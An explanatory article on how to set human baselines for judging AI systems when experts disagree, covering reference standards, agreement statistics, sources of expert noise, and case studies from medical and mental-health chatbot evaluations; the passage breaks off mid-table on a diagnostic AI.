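# Choosing a human baseline for AI decisions when experts disagree

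## What it means to judge an AI against people

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems often judge them by comparing them with humans. A hospital may want to know whether a program reads scans as well as its radiologists do, and an intelligence agency may want to know whether a model forecasts elections as well as its analysts do. The human judgments or performance used for the comparison are called the human baseline. Choosing a baseline is harder when competent people disagree, as they often do in medicine, law and forecasting, because someone has to decide whose answers to use and for what purpose.

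Suppose ten specialists read the same patient file independently. Six would admit the patient, three would keep the patient under observation for a few hours, and one would send the patient home. If an AI system reads the file and recommends observation, has it made a mistake?

Six of the specialists would presumably think so, and three would have written the same thing themselves. The votes alone cannot settle this, because "as good as a specialist" leaves three decisions open.

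### The reference standard, the comparison group and the acceptance rule

The reference standard is the set of answers that an evaluator treats as correct when scoring both the AI and the people. The comparison group is the people whose score the evaluator compares with the AI's. The acceptance rule is how the AI's score must compare with theirs for the AI to pass, for example "no worse than the average specialist".

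In one row of the table, the reference standard is the majority answer, "admit", the comparison group is the ten specialists, and the acceptance rule is that the AI must do no worse than the group's average. The AI scores 0. Six specialists score 1 and four score 0, so the group averages 0.6 and the AI fails. Each of the other rows changes one decision about how to judge the AI, and the AI passes every time.

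| Reference standard | Comparison group | Acceptance rule | AI | Group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | The ten specialists | No worse than the average | 0 | 0.6 | Fail |
| Any answer that at least three of the ten gave | The ten specialists | No worse than the average | 1 | 0.9 | Pass |
| Majority answer | Ten junior doctors, all of whom would discharge | No worse than the average | 0 | 0 | Pass |
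| Majority answer | The ten specialists | No worse than the lowest scorer | 0 | 0 | Pass |

A real evaluation would average scores over hundreds of files, but it would involve the same choices. There are reasons to use each variant. Junior doctors are a natural comparison group if they are on duty at night, though a pass against them means only that the patient would have fared no better without the AI. The lowest scorer is a possible baseline because a hospital that lets any of the ten decide alone has already accepted that level of performance, at least on this file. One objection is that a single doctor's odd decisions affect only that doctor's patients, while an AI system may repeat the same decision for every similar patient in the country.

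Real evaluations show the same sensitivity. *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy* (Shamshoian et al., 2026) tested a program that helps pathologists score HER2, a protein that guides the treatment of breast cancer. The program's measured accuracy was "highly dependent on reference panel composition", meaning that the same program scored differently depending on which experts supplied the answers.

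A reference standard can also differ from what most people think. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of ten AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), on topics such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility, and had 240 people recruited online rate the possible answers. On average, 63.51 percent of participants agreed with the benchmark's answer, and for 26.67 percent of the items, fewer than half did. One item was a remark that there was nothing wrong with some quotations or with discussing a woman's art. Most participants leaned towards calling it "supportive", but the official label was "unsupportive", perhaps because whoever chose it knew the conversation around the remark. An AI that answered as most people did would be marked wrong.

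"Human performance" can refer to very different comparison groups. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience in the field of their task. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A baseline set this way rises as more people try, even if they are no more skilled. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) treats the whole world's population as the ideal reference, but warns that this includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. An AI may therefore reach that "human level" before it matches an educated, healthy sample.

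Many published evaluations give few details about the people in their human baseline, or have no such baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks in a widely used toolkit for testing models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit and another stated the participants' screen resolution, although both could plausibly affect how well a person does. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited and how much time they had. It also asks developers with no human baseline to explain why one would be infeasible or uninformative.

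### The panel and the people it stands for

A hospital that cannot ask every specialist asks a panel of ten. The panel is meant to represent a wider group, perhaps every specialist in the country, called the reference population. Six votes out of ten to admit the patient are weak evidence about that population, because a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share who would admit runs from about 31 to 83 percent. This interval assumes that the ten were picked at random, so the estimate could be further off if they are colleagues of the program's developer.

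Most expert panels are small. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 318 medical studies in which a panel supplied the reference standard; 31 percent of them tested software such as AI. The median panel had three members. Only 2.4 percent of the studies used panels of ten or more, and 13 percent did not report panel size.

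The majority answer of a three-person panel depends partly on which experts are chosen. Suppose that specialists everywhere split exactly as the ten did, with 60 percent for admission, 30 percent for observation and 10 percent for discharge, and that a study draws three of them at random. The majority will choose admission about 65 percent of the time, observation about 22 percent and discharge about 3 percent. In the remaining 11 percent, all three will differ. The AI that recommends observation would be marked right in roughly one such study in five and wrong in about two-thirds of them, even though the patient and the profession are the same. Recording how sure each expert was would help readers see this, but only 5 percent of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed did so.

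Another approach is to aim at the reference population directly. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, compared one fixed AI system with five pathologists who looked for cell nuclei at 1,144 marked places on slides from five patients. Olayinka did not treat a consensus of the five as the truth. The quantity of interest was the chance that the AI's decision matches that of a future qualified reader, someone like the five but not one of them:

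θ = P(A = Y)

A is the AI's yes-or-no decision about a place on a slide, and Y is the new reader's answer about the same place. The AI's raw agreement with the five actual readers was about 55 percent. Two statistical models estimated its agreement with a future reader at about 53 percent and 58 percent. The estimate ranged from roughly 41 to 65 percent when Olayinka dropped individual slides or changed the assumed link between the AI's decisions and the readers' answers. Five readers and five slides are too few to give a more precise estimate without assumptions that nobody can check from the data.

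The readers' own answers also shifted. They judged most of the places twice, first without and later with suggestions from a different algorithm. Overall agreement with the AI was 54.7 percent both times, but readers switched between agreeing and disagreeing with it in 19.62 percent of the 5,188 paired judgments. The switches in each direction almost cancelled out. Olayinka still did not call the two conditions equivalent, because nobody had set in advance how small a difference would count as none. Evaluators who want to conclude that an AI is "as good as" a group of people need an acceptance rule that includes such a margin, set before they see the scores.

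### How to measure agreement among experts

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people give the same answers when they judge the same items independently. Evaluators need it to estimate how much another competent person would disagree, and therefore how much weight to give a disagreement with the AI.

The simplest measure is percent agreement. Ten specialists form 45 pairs. Both specialists would admit the patient in 15 pairs and observe the patient in 3, so 18 of the 45 pairs, or 40 percent, agree.

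Percent agreement includes matches that happen by luck. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, recounts the statistician Jacob Cohen's point that raters who don't know the right answer and guess will still agree some of the time. If one answer is rare, they can agree very often. Two doctors who each pick one patient in ten at random for admission will agree on about 82 percent of patients (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) without reading any of the files.

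Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose two specialists, A and B, each sort the same 100 files into "admit" and "do not admit":

| | B admits | B does not admit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A admits | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A does not admit | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 files, so the observed agreement is 0.70. If A admitted 60 percent of patients and B 50 percent with no regard to the files, they would both admit 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of them and both decline to admit 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and

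κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The specialists had a kappa of 0.4, meaning they achieved 40 percent of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can matter a great deal. In Olayinka's data, the readers said yes about 83 percent of the time and the AI about 52 percent, so chance alone would produce about 52 percent agreement. The observed 55 percent therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.06. This figure needs some caution, because kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other. Critics also object to its model of chance, since experts who are unsure seldom guess at random.

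Kappa in its original form works with only two raters and treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows for skipped items. It can also count near misses as smaller disagreements, so that "admit" against "observe" counts less than "admit" against "discharge". Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 0 means that the answers are unrelated to the items. A negative alpha means that the raters disagree more than they would by chance, as when two nurses grade urgency from 1 to 5 but one takes 1 as the most urgent and the other takes 5. In a small sample, a slightly negative value may be noise, but a clearly negative one usually leads the evaluator to recheck the instructions.

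For numerical ratings, such as an estimated risk of death, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between patients rather than differences between raters. At 0.80, four-fifths of the variation comes from the patients. Researchers have to choose between a version that counts it as disagreement when one doctor's estimates always run ten points above another's, and a version that leaves out such constant gaps. There are also separate versions for a single rater and for the average of several. The figure for an average is normally higher, so it overstates the reliability of any one doctor's ratings.

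The usual cut-offs do little to settle whether agreement is high enough. The kappa of 0.40 computed above is at the top of "fair" on the scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, while on Joseph Fleiss's scale it is the line below which agreement is "poor". Social scientists who follow Krippendorff's custom discard data with an alpha below 0.667 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha up to 0.80. These numbers are conventions, and Landis and Koch offered no evidence for theirs. Equally accurate readers can also fall on different sides of a cut-off depending on the number of possible answers. Two readers who are each right 85 percent of the time, with independent errors, reach a kappa of 0.49 if there are two equally common answers and 0.69 if there are ten. It seems more sensible to set the minimum by how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, as Krippendorff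 also advises.

Experts can largely agree and still be wrong. Ten specialists who learned from the same textbook can share its mistake, and Olayinka notes that a reader and an AI can agree while both are wrong. Detecting such errors requires an outcome check, which is a later fact that can show whether a judgment was right.

### Whether, when and by whom the answer is revealed

Medicine, law and forecasting all rely on experts who disagree, and an evaluator in each field has to make the same three decisions. The fields differ in what happens afterwards.

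Forecasting is the easiest case because the outcome serves as the reference standard. If the question is whether a government will fall before June, anyone can look up the answer in June. Evaluators still have to decide whether the AI should have to beat the average forecaster or the best one.

In medicine, an answer sometimes becomes available, usually late and often through the judgment of more doctors. *Symptom checkers* (2026), a review of research on apps that advise people whether to seek care, describes a "delayed-type reference standard" in which a panel waits for a set period, reviews what happened to the patient, and decides which action would have been appropriate. This requires follow-up by phone or other means, and researchers seldom do it. Of nine studies that used real patients with a broad range of complaints, seven recruited people at healthcare facilities and took the diagnoses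 from their records, which left out people who had stayed at home, perhaps on an app's advice.

*Taking a closer look* (2026), a trial of an app in German urgent-care practices, came closer to checking diagnoses against outcomes. It defined diagnostic accuracy as agreement with a committee of three general practitioners, who also saw patients' answers, where available, to a follow-up survey two to three weeks after the visit. Patients' outcomes therefore affected the score only through the three doctors' opinions. Treatment also limits what outcomes can show. If the hospital admits the patient in the ten-specialist case and the patient recovers, nobody learns how the patient would have done with a few hours of observation instead.

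A court's ruling binds the parties, but it is still a judgment made by people. Other judges on the same court sometimes dissent, and a higher court may reverse the ruling. An AI that predicted the losing side's argument would win was wrong about the ruling, but lawyers may disagree for years about whether it was also wrong about the law.

Experts sometimes disagree over a contested norm, a standard of good conduct that can't be settled by checking outcomes. For example, competent doctors may disagree about how hard to press a frightened patient who refuses treatment, even when they expect the same medical result.

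## Why qualified experts give different answers

The weight given to the four specialists who would not admit the patient depends on why the ten disagree. Competent people give different answers for at least four reasons, and each affects the human baseline differently.

The simplest reason experts give different answers is that some of them make mistakes. A specialist may misread a blood result, click the wrong box, or answer the same question differently at different times. An AI deserves no credit for matching a mistake. Evaluators can ask experts to check their own work, or collect more answers so that each mistake matters less.

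Experts can also disagree because they lack information. If the file doesn't say whether the patient lives alone, one doctor may assume that a spouse can watch for symptoms and another may not. They might agree if they knew. A baseline made from their votes would partly measure guesses about the patient's home, so it is better to add the fact or to accept "it depends on who is at home" as an answer.

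Some doctors are stricter than others year after year, even though they look for the same things. This matters little if an evaluator only wants to know which of two AI systems is better, because a strict rater marks both down. But if the acceptance rule is "at least 4 out of 5 on average", the choice of rater may decide whether a system passes. Evaluators can correct for strictness when every rater has judged the same cases.

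Specialists may also disagree about what good work is. One may care most about preventing a rare death, and another about sparing many patients a night in hospital. Extra facts and careful rereading won't make them agree, and the average of their answers may be a policy that neither would defend. Whoever sets the baseline has to choose one view or accept several.

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement in slightly different ways. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language data, cites an earlier scheme that lists sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity as causes. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish error, ambiguity, impossible tasks, subjectivity and the identity of the labeller, and stress that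 these problems can look the same in the finished labels but need different fixes.

Mistakes can account for much of the disagreement. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs, and explained their answers. They later reviewed their own explanations, then each other's. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.35 before any review, 0.50 after the self-checks and 0.69 after the peer checks. The second rise is harder to interpret, since peers may reject an unusual reading as well as a mistake. In *ToxiREX* (2026), people who labelled toxic comments gave identical answers for between 34 and 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected errors and set aside answers that were compatible with each other, agreement was at least 72 percent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from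 different readings of the comment.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein proposed a statistical division in their 2021 book *Noise*. They use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be identical, and "bias" for an average error in one direction. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's two main equations:

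mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is the variation between professionals who judge the same case. Level noise is the part that comes from differences in their average judgments, and pattern noise is the part that depends on the combination of person and case. Some pattern noise is stable, such as one doctor's lasting caution about chest pain in farmers. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue or a clinic running late.

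Suppose that two doctors estimate the risk of a heart attack, in percent, for the same two patients, and do so twice, a month apart:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Doctor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 28, 32 | 58, 62 | 45 |
| Doctor B | 48, 52 | 58, 62 | 55 |

The doctors' averages are each 5 points from the overall average of 50, so the level noise is 5. But B isn't always 10 points higher. The gap is 20 points for the first patient and nothing for the second, which leaves stable pattern noise of 5. Each doctor also wobbles by 2 points around a personal average for each patient, which is occasion noise. The squares add up to the average variance of the estimates for a single patient:

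5² + 5² + 2² = 54

If the doctors had given only one estimate per patient, nobody could have separated the stable pattern noise from the occasion noise.

Occasion noise, the variation in one expert's answers to the same case at different times, can be large. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which surgeons gave opinions on 19 test cases and later reviewed the same cases again. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed.

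An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers, because it only needs to see how much its people's answers differ. Measuring noise doesn't settle whether to reduce it. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman says the idea of noise applies mainly to organisations that want to speak with one voice, and that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical.

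The statistical division only partly matches the four causes. Slips mostly appear as occasion noise, strictness as level noise, and different guesses about missing facts as pattern noise. But a doctor may apply an unusual view of good care to every case, which looks the same as strictness in the data.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) make a strong case in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that experts can disagree on principle. They wrote messages like those people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the writer described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them, for a total of 360 responses.

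Three certified psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Two of the factors were how severe any harm could be and how likely it was. The others were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, actionability and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response conveys an AI's limits and advises professional help when needed. Before rating the responses, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings.

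Agreement was low on every factor. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, so even for active listening, differences between the responses accounted for less than a third of the variation in ratings. For boundaries, alpha was -0.203, with a 95 percent confidence interval well below zero. Alpha was also slightly negative for empathy and both harm factors, but those intervals included zero.

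One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a "2" on boundaries, while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. In later interviews, C reported giving high marks only when the response explicitly "reminded the user that they were AI" and not a professional. C reasoned that a chatbot cannot know how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

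The three experts also described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold answer could drive people away. Expert C emphasised culture and stage of development. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that an average of the three ratings does not represent any of them.

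The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their ratings differed from their shared mean by an average of 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.461 points for responses that risked punishing ADHD behaviour. The gap is statistically detectable (95 percent interval 0.024 to 0.256) but small on a five-point scale. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but the average for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

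### Principle, strictness or an unclear scale

With only three raters, one for each philosophy, it is hard to tell whether a rating reflects the philosophy or the rater's own habits. People asked to explain their ratings afterwards may also give tidier reasons than the ones they acted on. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

The negative alpha is also weaker evidence than it looks. Alpha counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement, so it can fall below zero even when they rank the responses identically. The psychiatrists' averages on boundaries were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13. Suppose that each rating were a shared score for the response plus a fixed personal amount. If alpha uses squared differences, the observed disagreement is the average squared gap between pairs of raters:

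(0.28² + 1.69² + 1.41²) / 3 = 1.64

The disagreement expected by chance is twice the variance of all the ratings together. The gaps between raters contribute 1.09 to it, and the real differences between responses contribute 2V, where V is the variance of the shared scores:

α = 1 − 1.64 / (1.09 + 2V)

With a variance of V = 0.135 (a standard deviation of 0.37 points), alpha is -0.20. This is almost exactly the published figure, even though these hypothetical raters never disagree about which response is better.

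The real psychiatrists did disagree about that, but less than a reader might conclude from the headline numbers. On the same assumption about alpha, the published means, ICC and alpha together imply an ICC of about 0.3 for boundaries in the version that ignores constant gaps between raters. This is still low, but it is positive, so the raters' scores tended to rise and fall together. The paper reports that C gave a "2" to 96 percent of the responses that A scored "4", but C gave a "2" to 92 percent of all responses, so the 96 percent figure is weak evidence of disagreement about individual responses.

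A constant gap can still reflect a difference of principle. If C requires a reminder that hardly any response contains, C will give almost every response a low mark. Only the interviews can distinguish this from ordinary strictness.

C's harm ratings are also relevant, but the paper describes the direction of those scales in two opposite ways. In the appendix rubric, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. The results section treats higher scores as more harm, so it interprets C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78, the highest of the three raters, as a sign that C found the responses the most dangerous. But the raters had the rubric on screen, and by its wording C found the responses the safest. On that reading, C was not the harshest judge on every count, contrary to the paper's description. A general tendency to mark low wouldn't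 explain C's ratings either, since C was harsh on boundaries and empathy but lenient on harm. A specific rule about disclosure fits the boundaries scores better.

The boundaries scale may have widened the gap. It describes a "2" as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a "4" requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A response that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and refers the user to a doctor fits neither description. C could reasonably mark it down for the missing disclaimer, and A could reward the referral. Two separate questions might have reduced the disagreement.

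Reliability can also be low because the responses being rated are similar in quality. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain care to patients leaving hospital, physicians gave most conversations a 4 or 5. They agreed on the general level of quality but could not reliably rank the conversations. Statistics such as the ICC depend on how well ratings distinguish one item from another, so they can be low even when all the ratings are close together. This may apply to the psychiatrists' harm ratings, where every rater's average was near or above 4.

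Clinicians can reach much higher agreement on similar material. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six trained clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, with three clinicians rating each conversation, and reached an alpha of 0.77. In an earlier round, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), pairs of clinicians gave matching ratings only 36 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the dimension. The paper attributes this to limited training and unclear answer options. The developers then changed the rubric and the training, but they also used different raters, so it is unclear which change helped most. The raters in the later round all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, and received feedback after every 30 conversations.

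Even then, the three clinicians disagreed on about 25 percent of the ratings, most often over whether a response was "Best Practice" or "High Potential for Harm". The rubric also included a rule on the question that divided A and C: a chatbot is rated lower if it fails to remind users that it is an AI. A clinician who thinks the reminder is unnecessary can still apply that rule consistently, so high agreement shows that the clinicians could follow the standard but doesn't show whether they would have chosen it.

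### HealthBench and the disagreement left unexplained

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. It scores each response against criteria written by physicians. Each criterion describes something the response should include or avoid, and is worth between -10 and +10 points. The language model GPT-4.1 decides whether the response meets each criterion. To check this grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether responses met 34 criteria that recur across conversations. The grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

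In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. In each case, physicians judged whether one response in one conversation met one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. Because they answered "met" 77 percent of the time, chance alone would produce disagreement on only about 35 percent, so chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.37.

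The analysis attributed 2.4 percent of the variance in the yes/no answers to the physician's identity and 15.8 percent to the criterion, leaving 81.8 percent unexplained. The physician's share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often physicians answered "met". When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

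The 81.8 percent includes both disagreement among physicians and real differences between good and bad responses, because the statistical model had no term for the case. For yes/no answers, the variance among physicians who judge the same case is half the rate at which two of them disagree, or about 0.11 here. The unexplained variance is 0.148, so roughly a quarter of it probably comes from differences between cases.

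Little else predicted which cases would divide physicians. No two medical specialties differed reliably in their level of disagreement. Criteria with more evaluative wording drew more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only about 1 percent of it. Physicians split more often on responses of middling quality than on clearly good or bad ones, but this is partly because a case with a divided vote is counted as middling.

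The most useful result concerns missing information. A separate group process had labelled the prompts in 8,526 of the cases by the kind of uncertainty they contained. More information could remove "reducible" uncertainty, such as that caused by missing context or an ambiguous phrase. "Irreducible" uncertainty is medical ambiguity that remains even with a full history.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases in dispute | Odds of dispute, compared with none |
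|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect on disagreement, although the confidence interval allows for odds of disagreement up to 25 percent higher. Two physicians who are unsure which treatment is better can still agree that a response admits the evidence is unsettled. The comparison was observational, and prompts with missing context may also have had criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the response asked for the right details. Adding the missing context would probably help, but most disputes would remain, because the labels explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

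### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Among the psychiatrists, who gave the rating mattered a great deal, and on boundaries it probably accounted for more than half of the variation. In HealthBench it accounted for 2.4 percent. The 2.4 percent figure shouldn't be compared with the ICC of 0.087, which is the share due to the responses. Both results can be true because the two groups answered different kinds of questions.

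If one psychiatrist is stricter than another and gives 3s instead of 4s on a five-point scale, the gap appears on every item, whereas two physicians with slightly different thresholds will give the same yes/no answer to most cases. HealthBench physicians also judged whether a response met a criterion that somebody else had chosen. If the criterion were "tells the user that it is an AI", A and C would presumably agree on whether a response met it, and the data would not record their dispute over whether it should be required. Specific items seem to help elsewhere too. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), narrow, case-specific items were more reproducible than broad ratings such as how clearly the system explained things.

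HealthBench's 2.4 percent is also an average over all the criteria, so C, who was harsh on boundaries and lenient on harm, might look ordinary by that measure. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, it accounted for around 8 percent of the total variance, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion. That is more than three times the share for general leniency, and it could include differences like the one between A and C.

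The studies also differ in the number of raters per case. All three psychiatrists rated everything, so a consistent difference between two of them was easy to see. In HealthBench, 94.1 percent of cases had exactly two graders, and you can't tell from a one-to-one split which grader is unusual or whether the same physicians keep taking the same side.

No one in either study was asked to grade the same item twice, so the results can't show whether a grader would have given the same answer on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of the unexplained disagreement would be occasion noise, which no feature of the case could predict.

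### A design that would separate the sources

A better study would have a larger panel judge the same set of responses, with each member judging at least some of them twice, several weeks apart. Each rating could then be divided as follows:

rating = case + rater + (rater × case) + occasion

Asking experts about the same case twice separates lasting differences between experts from each expert's own inconsistency. Suppose two physicians disagree on 22.5 percent of yes/no cases, and one physician asked twice gives a different answer on 10 percent. Inconsistency alone would produce disagreement on 10 percent of cases, and lasting differences between the physicians would account for the other 12.5 points. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of AI responses were, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Agreement between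 raters on similarity of meaning was low (alpha = 0.329), but individuals were highly consistent with themselves, so inconsistency cannot explain most of that disagreement.

The researchers could measure the effect of missing information by adding the relevant details to a random half of the files and checking how much less the experts disagree on those. The psychiatrists' interviews suggest that added details might reduce disagreement in mental health too. B described having to imagine the person who would receive each response, and supposed that other raters imagined someone else.

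To separate strictness from principle, raters could first say whether a response tells the user that it is an AI, and then whether a good response must do so. If they agree on the fact but not the requirement, they disagree about standards. If they agree on both but still give different scores, they are probably using the scale differently. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical framework before they start rating, which would also guard against explanations made up afterwards. The panel would need several people from each school of thought, so that one person's habits are not mistaken for the school's views.

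## Which people should set the bar

Even with every school of thought on the panel, an evaluator still has to choose whose level an AI must reach. The options include the person who would otherwise decide, the average practitioner, specialists, the best performers, a committee, and the people who live with the result.

### The person who would otherwise decide

If a clinic gives an AI the triage decisions that a junior doctor makes now, its patients gain whenever the AI decides better than that doctor, even if a professor in another city would decide better still. This is probably the most direct argument for any of the groups, because it compares what happens with the AI to what would happen without it.

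This baseline rewards poor staffing, because a hospital that has cut its night staff gives the AI an easier test than one that hasn't. An evaluator can instead compare the AI with the best arrangement the hospital could realistically afford, such as a specialist on call by phone or the same junior doctor with an AI's help.

Comparing the AI with an assisted doctor can change the result. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compared AI systems with doctors. Three of them also scored doctors who used the AI:

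| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning (50 doctors, GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Choosing treatment and next steps (92 doctors, GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Listing ten possible diagnoses (20 doctors, a version of PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

On treatment and next steps, the AI scored 8 points higher than doctors alone but less than a point higher than doctors who used it. A hospital that could offer its doctors the AI would have gained almost nothing more by replacing them. On diagnostic reasoning, doctors who used the AI scored only 2 points higher than doctors without it, and still 16 points below the AI alone. The two GPT-4 trials used only six and five written cases, and all three models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the gaps are today.

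### The average practitioner

If an AI takes over decisions from practitioners at random, results improve on average exactly when the AI does better than the average practitioner. In medicine, patients whose doctors are better than the AI would still get worse results. A hospital could leave those patients with their doctors, but it would need a record of each doctor's results to know which doctors are better than the AI.

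The average also depends on whom the evaluator counts. For example, Julien Anriot and colleagues studied the diagnosis of skin lesions in a paper that HMP Global (2026) dates to 3 June 2026 in *JAMA Dermatology*. According to *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026), 652 physicians in the study assigned lesions from a bank of 1,117 cases to nine diagnostic categories. For each case, they had the patient's demographic details, the lesion's history, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image, which is a magnified view of the skin. The bank was designed to include rare and difficult lesions.

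The most accurate of the three AI systems was a version of a model called PanDerm that used only the dermoscopic images. It chose the right category 72.2 percent of the time.

| Comparison group | Accuracy | PanDerm, at 72.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% | Ahead |
| All physicians | 65.9% | Ahead |
| 3 to 10 years | No significant difference from the AI | Level |
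| Over 10 years | 74.2% | Behind |

ReachMD also reports 68.2 percent for readers with "less than 3 years" of experience. That figure must exclude first-year readers, because the average for all physicians was lower.

The AI is 6.3 points ahead of the average physician, but this average depends on the mix of physicians who took the test. At a hospital with only doctors from the least and most experienced groups, the AI would beat the doctors' average unless at least about 87 percent of them had more than ten years' experience.

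Whether the AI falls short of the experts also depends on the acceptance rule. The experts' scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, according to the abstract reproduced on the French site cancer.fr (2026). If those scores follow a bell curve, about 36 percent were below the AI's average. The AI would therefore pass the rule "better than the weakest quarter of experts", although it fails "no worse than the average expert".

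The order reversed when the task was only to separate benign lesions from malignant ones. The AI correctly identified 94 percent of the benign lesions, and the physicians 65 percent. The AI's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of cancers caught and the share of benign lesions correctly identified, was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. These figures imply that the AI caught about 70 percent of the cancers and the physicians about 65 percent. The most experienced dermatologists caught the largest share, so someone who mainly fears a missed cancer could still prefer them, while someone who wants fewer needless biopsies might prefer the AI.

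### Specialists

A specialist baseline fits an AI that will handle cases that normally go to specialists, or one whose developer advertises specialist-level skill. This baseline may also keep a useful tool out of places that have no specialists. But its developer can make a more modest claim, such as that the tool does better than local general practitioners, and the evaluator can test that instead.

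Microsoft's diagnostic system shows how much depends on this. The journal *Science* published the company's evaluation on 22 October 2026. The system, MAI-DxO, starts with little information about a patient. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how it chooses questions, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive. The evaluation drew 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and added a second group, closer to what emergency doctors normally see. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

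| Cases | Doctors without references | Doctors with textbooks and online references | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 22% | 36% | 83% |

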